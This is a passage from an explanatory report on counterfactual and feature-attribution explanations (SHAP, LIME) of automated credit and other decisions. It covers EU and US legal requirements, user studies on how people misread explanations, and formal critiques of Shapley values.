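The points example shows why the three conflict. Once the applicant has built up a credit history and paid off the card, the lender refuses them at 5 points, for income and postcode. A higher income would now be enough for this applicant, but it doesn't guarantee everyone a loan, because someone with the other three marks has 6 points. Even a higher income and a different postcode don't guarantee one, because a short credit history and a high card balance add up to 5. A guaranteed explanation has to include something the applicant already has, such as the long credit history. The lender can therefore list only the changes and give no guarantee, add the conditions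 that must stay as they are, or give some applicants no explanation.

Giving every refused applicant the same explanation can also conflict with listing only changes. In the points example, the lender refuses nine of the 16 possible applications. Each favourable value, such as a high income, appears in at least one of those nine, so it would not be a change for that applicant. The lender therefore has to tailor its explanations or mention values that some applicants already have.

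An explanation can also fail to guarantee a different outcome if it identifies what should change but not the new value. Amgoud and Cooper describe a system that suggests where to take a friend, depending on the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. On a freezing day, with a friend who likes reading, it suggests the cinema. It would suggest the beach if the day were hot or the mountains if the friend liked skiing, but it would still suggest the cinema if the day were mild or the friend liked climbing. Changing both the temperature and the activity doesn't guarantee a different suggestion either, since the system also suggests the cinema on a mild day for a friend who likes skiing. So "if it had not been freezing" is not a reliable explanation, and neither is any other explanation that doesn't specify the new values.

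The nine properties distinguish five types of counterfactual explanation. Amgoud and Cooper show that nearly all existing methods produce the least demanding type, which guarantees a different decision only if everything else stays the same. They think people may prefer explanations that identify which of their present values to change, because these are shorter, but such explanations don't always exist. They infer this preference from psychological research rather than from a test.

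The theorems don't show which property a lender should give up. An applicant who wants personal advice loses little when explanations are tailored, but tailored explanations make it harder for a regulator to check that the lender treats people consistently.

### Whether one counterfactual satisfies the law

The law partly limits this discretion. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The leading judgment on this phrase is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman in Austria a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet then gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, but refused to disclose more, claiming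 that its method was a trade secret.

The judges held that the woman had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. But they said the Austrian court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have changed the result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, and Langenbucher's *Explainable AI as a Component of Building Trust* suggests, in line with the judgment, that they might be useful.

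One counterfactual would probably still fall short, because the Court of Justice of the European Union says the explanation must also let people understand which of their data the company used. "With a higher income and a lower card balance, you would have got the loan" doesn't reveal that the lender also used credit history and postcode. The main purpose of the right is to let people contest the decision, and applicants can't contest the use of their postcode if they don't know about it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a similar point by the legal scholars Edwards and Veale, that even an accurate account of which features counted is not meaningful if the person can't use it to contest or correct anything. A safer explanation would list all the data used, describe how the lender adds up the points, and give one or more counterfactuals as examples.

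The judgment also weakens secrecy as a reason for disclosing so little. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot exempt trade secrets from disclosure as a general rule.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right for people affected by decisions based on certain high-risk systems. The organisation that uses the system must explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". A counterfactual doesn't show whether the system's score settled the matter or an employee merely took it into account, and the features it changes may be the easiest to change relative to their weight in the model, rather than the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so it matters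 most for decisions that a person makes with the help of a model, which may fall outside the rules on fully automated decisions.

It is unclear whether a loan applicant can rely on Article 86 before December 2027. As SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains, the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026, and the amendment postpones only some obligations and categories of system. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness, start on 2 December 2027, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Article 86 gives a right to the person affected rather than setting a requirement for the system, but the right applies only if the system is high-risk.

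No single explanation is likely to satisfy every European rule. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues examined several areas of law, including data protection and product liability, in *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024), and concluded that these areas require explanations with different properties. They found that existing methods did not fully meet these requirements, particularly on correctness.

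American credit law addresses reasons more directly. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must disclose the actual reasons, including every factor that was a principal reason. The official interpretation, first published in 1985, allows lenders to be vague about how a factor counted. Barocas and colleagues note that a lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the period was too short. A counterfactual therefore gives more detail than the rule requires, but it may omit a reason that the lender must disclose.

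In the points example, "income and card balance" omits credit history, which ranks second in one of the two comparisons the official interpretation suggests. If credit history is a principal reason, giving only this counterfactual does not comply. The lender could list all four marks, since four reasons is the customary maximum. That would reveal the postcode, but the applicant still wouldn't know which changes would have been enough to get the loan.

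## How people read counterfactual explanations

Whether an incomplete explanation misleads applicants depends on how they interpret it. The objections imply that people will make two mistakes: believing that the features in a counterfactual mattered most, and believing that the features it leaves out did not matter. Researchers have tested the first directly and the second only in passing. Many people make the first mistake, but they misread other kinds of explanation at least as often.

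### Mistaking changed features for important ones

Xuan, Small and colleagues carried out the most direct test in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*. They recruited 200 people online in the UK, 79% of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw four explanations from an imaginary health app that rates people's risk of a chronic disease as high or low. The explanations differed in format, and each concerned a different patient and disease so that people couldn't carry over what they had learned. The app used either a logistic regression or a decision tree, which are simple enough that the researchers could be sure every explanation was accurate.

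In one counterfactual, the app would have rated a patient low-risk if their glucose level had been 150 and their body mass index 30. People then judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The first tested what they had learned from the explanation, for example whether the lower body mass index alone would have been enough. The second was that glucose and body mass index were the most influential of the seven factors for this patient. Nobody can infer that from a counterfactual, because the search for one also favours features that are easy to change.

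| Format | Correct on what it stated | Recognised what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Plot of the outcome as two features vary | 85% | Significantly below 39% |
| Importance of each feature to the whole model | 68% | Significantly below 39% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | Significantly below 39% |

Only 39% recognized that the counterfactual did not show which factors were most influential, but this was the best result of the four. The comparison with the plot is particularly fair because people judged the same statement about glucose and body mass index. They understood the plot much better than the counterfactual, but were more likely to draw an unsupported conclusion from it. So the experiment supports the objection but gives no reason to single out counterfactuals. People seem to expect any explanation to contain the answer, since they chose "cannot infer"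 for fewer than a quarter of the questions, although it was correct for half.

The global feature importance chart showed how heavily the model relies on each factor across all patients, so the result doesn't cover how people read SHAP or LIME scores for a single case. The second statement used with this chart was also different, and was about whether raising certain factors would raise the predicted risk.

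The percentages measure the mistake only roughly. People who called the statement about influence false were also marked wrong, although they had not concluded that the two factors mattered most. Others may have agreed with it because they already knew that glucose and weight affect health. The 53% may be too low, because the right answers follow only if the counterfactual is the smallest change that works. A careful reader who didn't assume this would have chosen "cannot infer" and been marked wrong.

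People also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. For the importance chart and the model itself, those who wrongly thought they could infer an answer were significantly more confident than those who saw that they couldn't. For counterfactuals and the plot, the difference was not significant. People found counterfactuals harder to understand than the chart or the plot, and less detailed than any other format. Perhaps people shown counterfactuals were more cautious because they sensed that something was missing.

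### How people fill the gaps

Three of the same researchers interviewed nine people without training in machine learning to find out how people reach such conclusions (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026, *Explanation Navigator*). They showed the participants three explanations of why an applicant for a higher credit card limit had scored only 31: a counterfactual, a set of SHAP scores, and a set of response curves, which show how the score would change if one feature varied and the rest stayed fixed.

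All nine people understood that the applicant would have to make all the changes in the counterfactual together, but most also drew conclusions that the explanations do not support.

| Explanation | Unsupported conclusion | People, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | The features that change mattered most | 7 |
| Counterfactual | The direction of a change shows how the present value affected the score | 4 |
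| SHAP scores | A feature's score shows what would happen if the feature increased | 4 |
| SHAP scores | The signs show how the applicant should change | 3 |
| Response curves | The size or shape of a curve shows how important the feature was | 9 |
| Response curves | Other applicants have the same curves | 9 |

A negative SHAP score for the number of existing loans could mean that the applicant has too many or too few, so it doesn't show whether having more or fewer would help. A steep curve of the model's score against a feature shows that changing the feature would move the score, but not how much its current value contributed.

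The interviewers asked which three features had the biggest impact, a question that suggests there is an answer. They also recruited only nine people, through flyers on social media. The figures therefore show that these misreadings occur and how people arrive at them, but not how common they are among loan applicants.

Because the counterfactual did not mention the number of loans, one interviewee took this as confirmation that the number had counted in the applicant's favour. By the same reasoning, an applicant in the points example who hears only about income and card balance might regard their short credit history as a strength, although it added 3 adverse points.

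People seem to value hearing about an additional factor when given the choice. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (2026) tested "even if" explanations, which describe a change that would not have altered the decision, such as "even if you had asked for a smaller loan, you would still have been refused". Participants compared a basic version with one that also named a hidden feature supporting the outcome. They found the longer version more useful in 69% of choices about accepted loans and 80% of choices about rejected ones. But participants saw both versions, and an applicant who receives only the shorter one may not notice that anything is missing.

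### Correcting a misreading

In the second stage of the interviews, participants saw all three explanations together on a dashboard that contained the answer to every question, but this did not reliably help them correct their mistakes. They tended to settle on the explanation they found most intuitive and use it for everything. When another explanation seemed to agree, they took this as confirmation, and some ignored explanations that didn't.

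A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation did no better. One participant read the SHAP scores and still thought the features in the counterfactual were the important ones. The chatbot had given the correct information but hadn't pointed out the error in the original inference.

Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi therefore built an assistant that corrects the inference first. If someone looking at a response curve asks which feature mattered most, the assistant explains why the curve can't show this, then presents an explanation that can, such as the SHAP scores. Günther and colleagues' explanation cards also state the limits of an explanation, but in advance rather than in response to a question.

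The researchers tested the assistant online with 316 people, using SHAP scores and response curves but not counterfactuals. One group saw only the explanation and a brief note on what it showed. A second used a version of the assistant that explained the limits but offered no further explanation, and a third used the full version. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the assistant's help. The right answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the share of those six that people got right.

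| Group | SHAP scores | Response curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Assistant explains the limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Assistant explains the limits and shows a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

These are large improvements. Accuracy also rose on the questions that the SHAP scores did answer, from 67.6% to 80.4% with the full assistant, so people had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" every time. But people who had used the full assistant still missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

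Part of the gain may come from practice. People in the assistant groups had to ask at least ten questions and spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 minutes for those who saw only the explanation. They also took the test straight afterwards, so it is unclear how long the benefit lasts. A loan applicant who reads one letter would get much less help. The online test left out counterfactuals, so nobody yet knows if the assistant would stop people from ranking features by whether they appear in one.

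### From the model to the world

A related mistake is to treat a fact about the model as a fact about the world, and a short written warning has reduced it. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. An AI system predicted that he earned less than £30,000. One group also read counterfactuals for nine factors, including some absurd ones, such as that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

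People who read the counterfactuals were more willing to recommend the changes to Tom than people who saw only the prediction, but they didn't consider the factors significantly better predictors of salary. The counterfactuals apparently made the factors seem more like causes.

In a second experiment, with 271 people, some participants also read a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, and that neither the factors nor the explanations show what causes a higher salary. Their recommendations fell to about the level of people who had seen no counterfactuals.

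The effect in the first experiment was fairly small, and Tešić and Hahn made up the explanations, each of which changed a single factor. The mistake also has different consequences for a loan. The AI system has no influence over Tom's salary, so changing its prediction would not raise that salary. A lender's model decides who gets a loan, so the suggested changes may help an applicant get one. The danger is that the applicant will believe the changes have also made the loan affordable.

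### Satisfaction and understanding

People often like counterfactual explanations more than they benefit from them. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested 127 people with a simulated app that predicts whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Participants went through 40 cases with feedback and then 40 more without it. During the first 40, one group read counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 5. Another group read causal explanations, such as "John was over the limit because he drank 5 units", and a control group read only the outcome.

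| | Counterfactual | Causal | Outcome only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, both phases | 63.6% | 61.4% | 59.0% |
| Satisfaction, summed ratings | 27.8 | 22.8 | 25.9 |
| Trust, summed ratings | 26.2 | 20.2 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted the app's output significantly better than the control group, but only by 4.6 percentage points, and not significantly better than the causal group. It was much more satisfied than the causal group and trusted the app more, but it did not differ significantly on either measure from the people who received no explanation. The high ratings for counterfactuals may therefore partly reflect a dislike of the causal explanations, which only repeated a number already on the screen.

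*How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) compared the two kinds of explanation again and added an unfamiliar subject, the safe handling of chemicals. In the first experiment, 177 participants rated counterfactuals as more helpful but predicted the app's decisions equally well with either kind. Their predictions were 66% correct for alcohol and 56% for chemicals, where guessing would give 50%. So even after studying 16 decisions with explanations, people could barely predict the app's decisions in an unfamiliar field. Most loan applicants know more about their own finances than about how a lender scores them, so predicting a loan decision may be more like the chemicals task than the alcohol task.

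In the second experiment, 173 people imagined that each case was their own and decided whether they would drive or handle the chemical. Here counterfactuals led to more accurate decisions overall, judged by agreement with the app. The advantage came from cases with a good outcome, such as being under the limit, while for bad outcomes people did better after causal explanations. Celar and Byrne suggest that an explanation is more effective if it mentions the bad outcome, which a counterfactual does only when the actual outcome was good. A counterfactual given to a refused loan applicant instead mentions the good outcome, getting the loan. Extending the finding to such applicants is tentative, since the results varied between individual cases and the experiment did not involve applications.

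Two further experiments used an app that was always wrong. People rated its explanations as less helpful for alcohol than for chemicals, the reverse of the pattern for the correct app. Presumably they could recognise a bad explanation only when they knew the subject.

Counterfactual explanations sometimes improve understanding more than satisfaction, and sometimes the reverse. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) cites an experiment by Wang and Yin in which counterfactuals improved people's understanding of an AI system's decisions without reliably making them more confident. An appealing explanation can also change what people do, which is useful only if the system is right. *Imaginative Thought*, a review, describes experiments in which between a third and nearly half of participants abandoned their own choice for the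 AI system's after reading a counterfactual. The corresponding causal explanation did not seem to have this effect.

### Ranges instead of single values

A counterfactual is more informative when it gives a range for each feature instead of a single value. Such an interval counterfactual describes a box of inputs that all produce the different result. A method that required a reasonably wide box would not have produced the advice to save $14,000 that the bank customer received in the earlier example.

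Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested interval counterfactuals with 236 people, who estimated house prices with the help of an AI system. One group received interval counterfactuals, in which each interval covered 10% of a feature's full range. A second group received ordinary counterfactuals, which described a house that the system would have valued at €50,000 less. A third group received SHAP scores, and a fourth received no explanation.

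The experiment had three stages:

1. **Estimating prices with help:** People saw the system's prediction and the explanation. Only the interval group estimated the true prices significantly better than the group without explanations.
2. **Predicting the system:** People saw only the details of a house and had to guess what the system would predict. No group did significantly better than another.
3. **Choosing whom to trust:** People chose between their own estimate and the system's. The interval group chose the system significantly more often than the group without explanations, but this difference disappeared when three of the ten features were hidden.

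The results of Röber and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that interval counterfactuals are clearly superior. The groups given ordinary counterfactuals or SHAP scores also tended to estimate prices better than the group without explanations, and the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not significant. There was no evidence in the second stage that interval counterfactuals helped people understand the model well enough to predict it.

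Relying more on the system was reasonable here, because people generally made larger errors by themselves. But Röber and colleagues never varied the system's accuracy, so they could not test whether ranges help people notice when it is wrong. They also did not ask which features people thought were most important. Almost all the participants had a degree, unlike many loan applicants.

### What developers measure and what people value

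Most proposals for counterfactual methods involve no tests with people. Developers usually compare methods using automated measures, such as the number of features changed or the distance from the original input. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared seven of these measures with ratings from 167 people. The participants rated 85 counterfactuals about edible and poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease on whether each explanation was understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and whether the model's prediction seemed accurate.

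Across all 85 explanations, only one of the seven measures, the trust score, correlated significantly with the combined ratings. The trust score compares how close the altered input is to real cases in its new class and in other classes. Its correlation was 0.31, while the other six were below 0.1 in size. One of those six measures was how many of the features with the highest SHAP scores the counterfactual changes. People's ratings were therefore almost unrelated to whether an explanation included the features that SHAP ranks as important, so a reader's approval does not rule out a misleading selection of features.

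The direction of the correlations also varied by topic. For mushrooms, several measures, including the number of changed features, correlated negatively with the ratings, while for obesity most correlations were positive. Liedeker and colleagues infer that people wanted fewer changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. This assumes that higher numbers meant better ratings, but the questionnaire used 1 for "definitely yes" and 4 for "definitely no", and the paper doesn't mention reversing the scale. The overall correlations are weak whichever way the scale runs, and combining the measures did not reliably predict the ratings either.

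The study had only 25 to 30 explanations per subject, so it could reliably detect only strong relationships within each subject. It also used a single method to generate the counterfactuals. The results still show that a good score on these measures is poor evidence that people will find an explanation useful.

One reason may be that the measures treat everyone alike. In a pilot study for *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), people often disagreed with the fixed weights assigned to changes in each feature. They also often rejected counterfactuals that changed a feature by more than they personally considered acceptable.

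## Whether SHAP and LIME escape the objections

SHAP and LIME, the two best-known feature attribution methods, seem to only partly avoid the two problems with counterfactual explanations. They can score every feature, so none has to be left out, and the scores show how the features rank. But lenders often shorten the list before an applicant sees it, and changing a highly ranked feature would not necessarily change the decision.

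### How SHAP computes its numbers

Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The method divides a model's output among the features:

1. It starts from a base value, the average output over a reference population. This is the best guess about an applicant of whom nothing is known.
2. It reveals the applicant's features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output.
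3. It repeats this for every possible order of the features and averages each feature's changes.

The average is the feature's Shapley value. If there are $M$ features and $v(S)$ is the expected output once the features in $S$ are known, the value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

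Lundberg and Lee proved that only SHAP values have three properties together. The SHAP values and the base value add up to the model's output (local accuracy). A feature missing from the input gets a value of zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its value does not fall (consistency).

In the loan example, suppose the reference value of each feature is the absence of the mark, so the base value is 0. Each mark adds the same number of points regardless of the order in which the marks are added, so the Shapley values for the score are 4, 3, 2 and 1.

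Shapley values also depend on the reference population. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value is the feature's weight times the gap between the applicant's value and the average. If half of all applicants have each mark, the base value is 5 and the Shapley values are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5. The American guidance on principal reasons allows lenders to use these gaps from the average applicant, but they don't show the effect of clearing a mark. An applicant who subtracted all four values from 10 would expect clearing every mark to leave 5 points and lead to another refusal, but it would actually leave 0 points.

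Four features can be put in 24 orders, but 20 features can be put in more than two quintillion, so SHAP usually estimates the values from a sample of these orders. Most models also cannot run with features missing, so SHAP fills the gaps with values from the data, often assuming that the features are independent.

### How LIME computes its numbers

LIME fits a simple equation to the model's behaviour around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) described it in *Why Should I Trust You?*:

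1. Describe the case as a list of components that can be on or off, such as the words in a document.
2. Switch off random selections of components and run the model on each altered case.
3. Give each altered case a weight that depends on how close it is to the real one.
4. Fit a linear equation to the model's outputs, using at most $K$ components. The coefficients are the explanation.

For the loan decision, a denial counts as 1, an approval counts as 0, and all 16 combinations of marks have the same weight. Each coefficient is then the denial rate for applications with that mark minus the rate for those without it. The coefficients are 5/8 for income, 3/8 for credit history, 3/8 for card balance and 1/8 for postcode, the same shares as in the earlier count of how often each mark changes the decision.

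Other weights can give very different results. Suppose the weights fall so steeply with distance that only the real application and the four applications with one mark cleared count. All five are denials, so the coefficients are all zero. So whether the marks seem to matter depends on how wide a neighbourhood the developer chooses.

Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression returns the Shapley values used in SHAP if the weights follow a particular formula. With four features, the formula gives combinations of one or three marks a weight of 1/4 and combinations of two a weight of 1/8. The equation must also match the model exactly when all the marks are present and when none are, which LIME's own weights do not guarantee. In the equally weighted example, the fitted equation gives this applicant's denial a value of about 1.31 instead of 1.

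### The same numbers for two different lenders

SHAP can also explain the decision instead of the score. In the loan example, this means adding the marks in each of the 24 orders and noting which mark brings the total to 5. Income does so in 10 orders, credit history and card balance in 6 each, and postcode in 2.

| Mark | SHAP, score | SHAP, decision | LIME, decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 4 | 10/24 | 5/8 |
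| Short credit history | 3 | 6/24 | 3/8 |
| High card balance | 2 | 6/24 | 3/8 |
| Postcode | 1 | 2/24 | 1/8 |

All four marks appear, including the postcode, which the shortest counterfactuals omit. Credit history and card balance are correctly rated as equal for the decision, because they have the same influence on it.

But the applicant still can't tell which changes would get them the loan. Suppose a second lender uses the same points but is slightly more generous, refusing applicants at 6 points instead of 5. Both sets of numbers for the decision stay the same, but the minimal counterfactual sets change.

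| Lender refuses at | Changes that would get the loan |
|---|---|
| 5 points | Income and credit history; income and card balance; credit history, card balance and postcode |
| 6 points | Income and credit history; income and card balance; income and postcode; credit history and card balance |

An applicant who built up a credit history and paid off the card would get the loan from the generous lender but be refused by the original one.

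SHAP values for the score are more useful in this case. Someone who knew that the marks add 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and that the lender's threshold for refusal is 5, could work out every counterfactual. However, SHAP's output does not include the threshold. The calculation also works only because the model adds up its features and SHAP compares each mark with its absence.

### Shortened lists

A complete list of attributions answers the omission objection, at least in the loan example, but people rarely want to read hundreds of numbers. LIME limits the list to $K$ features, and with $K$ set to 3 it would leave out the postcode again.

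American companies commonly rank features with SHAP or LIME and put the top few in the letter to a rejected credit applicant, according to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon et al., 2024). The paper describes a person whom a credit model refused. The four features with the largest SHAP values included age, which nobody can change, and credit utilisation, which would not have reversed the decision at any value. None of the four could have secured approval on its own, but either of two unlisted features, monthly income and having multiple credit lines, could have. Cheon and colleagues call such lists reasons without recourse.

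They propose ranking features by responsiveness instead, the share of possible changes to one feature that would lead to approval. In their example, a 24-year-old applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The applicant could reduce the number of loans to two, one or zero, and two of these three changes would lead to approval, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor would always lead to approval, so having a guarantor scores 1, while age scores 0.

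Responsiveness is useful when one change is enough to reverse the decision. In the loan example, no single change is enough, so every mark scores 0, just as every mark fails the but-for test. Cheon and colleagues suggest warning applicants in such cases not to treat the features as independent. The applicant would still have to find out which marks to clear together.

### Three rules with identical values

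Even a complete list can hide how features work together. Fernández-Loría and colleagues show this with three small systems that each have three yes-or-no features. In the case to explain, all three features equal 1, and their reference value is 0. Each system acts if its score is at least 1.

The first system's score is

$$A_1+A_2+10A_1A_3+10A_2A_3$$

which is 22 for this case. The Shapley values are 6 for $A_1$, 6 for $A_2$ and 10 for $A_3$. Yet $A_3$ can never affect the decision. It raises the score only if $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present, and either of those already brings the score to 1.

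An obvious remedy is to compute the values for the decision, which gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. But the other two systems have exactly the same values for their decisions. The second uses the score $A_1A_2$, and the third uses

$$(A_1+A_2)(1-A_3)-A_1A_2(2-3A_3)$$

| The system acts if | Shapley values for the decision | What would change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ or $A_2$ is present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Removing $A_1$ and $A_2$ together |
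| $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Removing either $A_1$ or $A_2$ |
| All three are present, or exactly one of $A_1$ and $A_2$ without $A_3$ | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | Removing any one of the three |

The third system is the earlier example in which a feature's effects cancel out. Adding $A_3$ switches the decision on in two of the six orders, switches it off in two and has no effect in the other two.

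The third rule is contrived, and a lender is unlikely to use anything like it. The first two are ordinary, and the difference between them matters to applicants because it determines whether they must make both changes or just one. The same ambiguity arose with a real loan application in the Lending Club study, where SHAP's weights stayed the same after the lender tightened its threshold.

### Testing the top-ranked features

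Kommiya Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues tested whether features that rank highly under LIME and SHAP can change a model's prediction. For 200 cases from each of three datasets, they had DiCE and Wachter and colleagues' method search for counterfactuals under two restrictions:

- **Necessity:** The search could change only the feature ranked first, second or third. The more often it succeeded, the more necessary the feature.
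- **Sufficiency:** The search could change everything except that feature. The more often this made it fail, the more sufficient the feature.

On the German Credit data, which has 20 features, changing one of the top three features changed the model's decision in less than 50% of attempts, and often in less than 30%. Changing the features outside the top three changed the decision almost every time. Holding a top feature fixed made almost no difference, so its sufficiency was close to zero.

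The LendingClub data were a partial exception because one feature, loan grade, dominated. LIME ranked it first in 98% of cases and SHAP in 73%. When the search had to find only one counterfactual, changing LIME's top feature almost always produced one. Even so, sufficiency stayed below 20%.

These results are less damaging than they may seem. The comparison with the remaining features is lopsided on the German data, where it sets one feature against 17. The measure also counts distinct counterfactuals, and the searches asked for up to eight per case, but changing only a seven-level loan grade can produce at most six. Necessity generally followed the rankings, with higher-ranked features more likely to change the prediction. The main exception was the feature LIME ranked second on the census data, usually education.

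The loan example helps to interpret the low scores. Income ranks first by every method, but clearing it alone leaves 6 points, so it fails the necessity test. It also fails the sufficiency test, because clearing the other three marks gets the applicant the loan with income unchanged. Yet income does have the most power over the decision, so a top-ranked feature can fail both tests without the ranking being wrong. The ranking does not imply that changing income is enough to get the loan, or that no other change would work.

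### What an attribution reveals about small changes

Applicants may hope to learn at least whether raising or lowering a feature would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that SHAP cannot guarantee even this for complex models. Their theorems cover every method with two properties. It must be complete, so that the attributions add up to the difference between the actual output and the average:

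$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x)-\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

The attribution method must also be linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

Completeness causes trouble even when a model uses only one feature, such as income. The SHAP value of income is then the applicant's score minus the average score. If the applicant's score is average, income gets a value of zero, even if every extra pound would raise the score steeply.

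The general argument works the same way. For any behaviour near the applicant, such as a score that rises with income, and any attribution value, there is a model that has both. This is because a model's outputs for very different people can change the average used to calculate the attribution without changing its scores near the applicant. Two models can therefore have the same attribution even if, near the applicant, the score rises with income in one and falls in the other.

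Now suppose someone uses the attribution to judge whether the score rises or falls. Let specificity be the rate of correct answers they can guarantee for models of the first kind, and sensitivity the rate for models of the second. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 on both, which also adds up to 1.

The theorem applies to classes of models flexible enough to include such pairs, as neural networks usually are, but not to linear models. Like the informativeness theorem, it concerns what someone can conclude without further knowledge of the model, so SHAP might still work well on the models developers actually train.

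Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three sets of images, then used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. LIME, which is not complete, did much better on some of the tabular tasks but not on others, and no method beat guessing on images.

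Günther and colleagues explain that in an additive model, which sums a separate function of each feature, changing one feature changes its SHAP value by exactly as much as it changes the output. When features interact, the two changes can differ, even in sign. In their example, a model predicts heart disease, and among patients similar to a given patient, the SHAP value of age rises with age. But raising this patient's age lowers the predicted risk, because the SHAP values of other features also change.

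Günther and colleagues designed an explanation card for this problem. The card plots the range of changes in the prediction that result from varying the age of each of the 50 most similar patients. If the range is wide, the doctor knows not to infer the effect of age from the SHAP values.

The card works by running the model on altered inputs, which Bilodeau and colleagues also recommend. They estimate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether small changes to ten features affect a model's output, with no false alarms and a detection rate above 90%, provided the output can change only at a limited rate. A lender can easily do this, and in the loan example 16 runs reveal everything. An applicant usually can't run the model and would need the lender to report the results.

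### A value of zero for the only relevant feature

A separate line of criticism concerns how SHAP divides credit among features. It began with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), which showed that an irrelevant feature can get a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. A feature is relevant here if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, which is a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. Equivalently, it belongs to at least one minimal set of features that can change the prediction when they may take any of their possible values.

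Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) give a very small example in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*. The model has two features, and the first row is the case to explain.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

When $x_1$ is 1, the output is 1 whatever $x_2$ is, so only $x_1$ is relevant. The average output is 0.75. Revealing $x_1$ first raises the expected output by 0.25, to 1, and $x_2$ then adds nothing. Revealing $x_2$ first raises it by 0.5, to 1.25, and $x_1$ then lowers it by 0.25. Averaged over the two orders, the contribution of $x_1$ is 0 and that of $x_2$ is 0.25.

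Létoffé and colleagues describe similar failures in models with continuous outputs, including ones without sudden jumps. They want researchers to reassess the most significant findings that rest on SHAP.

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) blames the quantity that SHAP divides up, the expected output, and not Shapley values in general. The corrected scores replace it with a yes-or-no test:

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the values of the features in } S \text{ guarantee the output}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

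In the two-feature example, the corrected score is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. In general, a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

The correction also fixes the scores for the third of Fernández-Loría and colleagues' systems, where only all three features together guarantee the decision, so each gets 1/3. But the first two systems still share the scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0. In the loan example, a set of marks guarantees a denial exactly when it adds up to at least 5 points, so the corrected scores equal the Shapley values for the decision. They are also the same for the lender that refuses at 6. The corrected scores remove false zeros, but they still don't show which changes work together.

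The corrected scores can differ greatly from SHAP's. Létoffé and colleagues compared the two rankings on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and focuses on the top five features. The average overlap was 0.84 on one dataset, below 0.1 on another and zero on the digits. Their conclusion that there is "essentially no correlation" is too strong for the datasets with high overlap. For complex models, their software checks the guarantee only against a sample of cases, so it may treat a set of features as sufficient only because the sample contains no exception.

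### Whether attribution answers a different question

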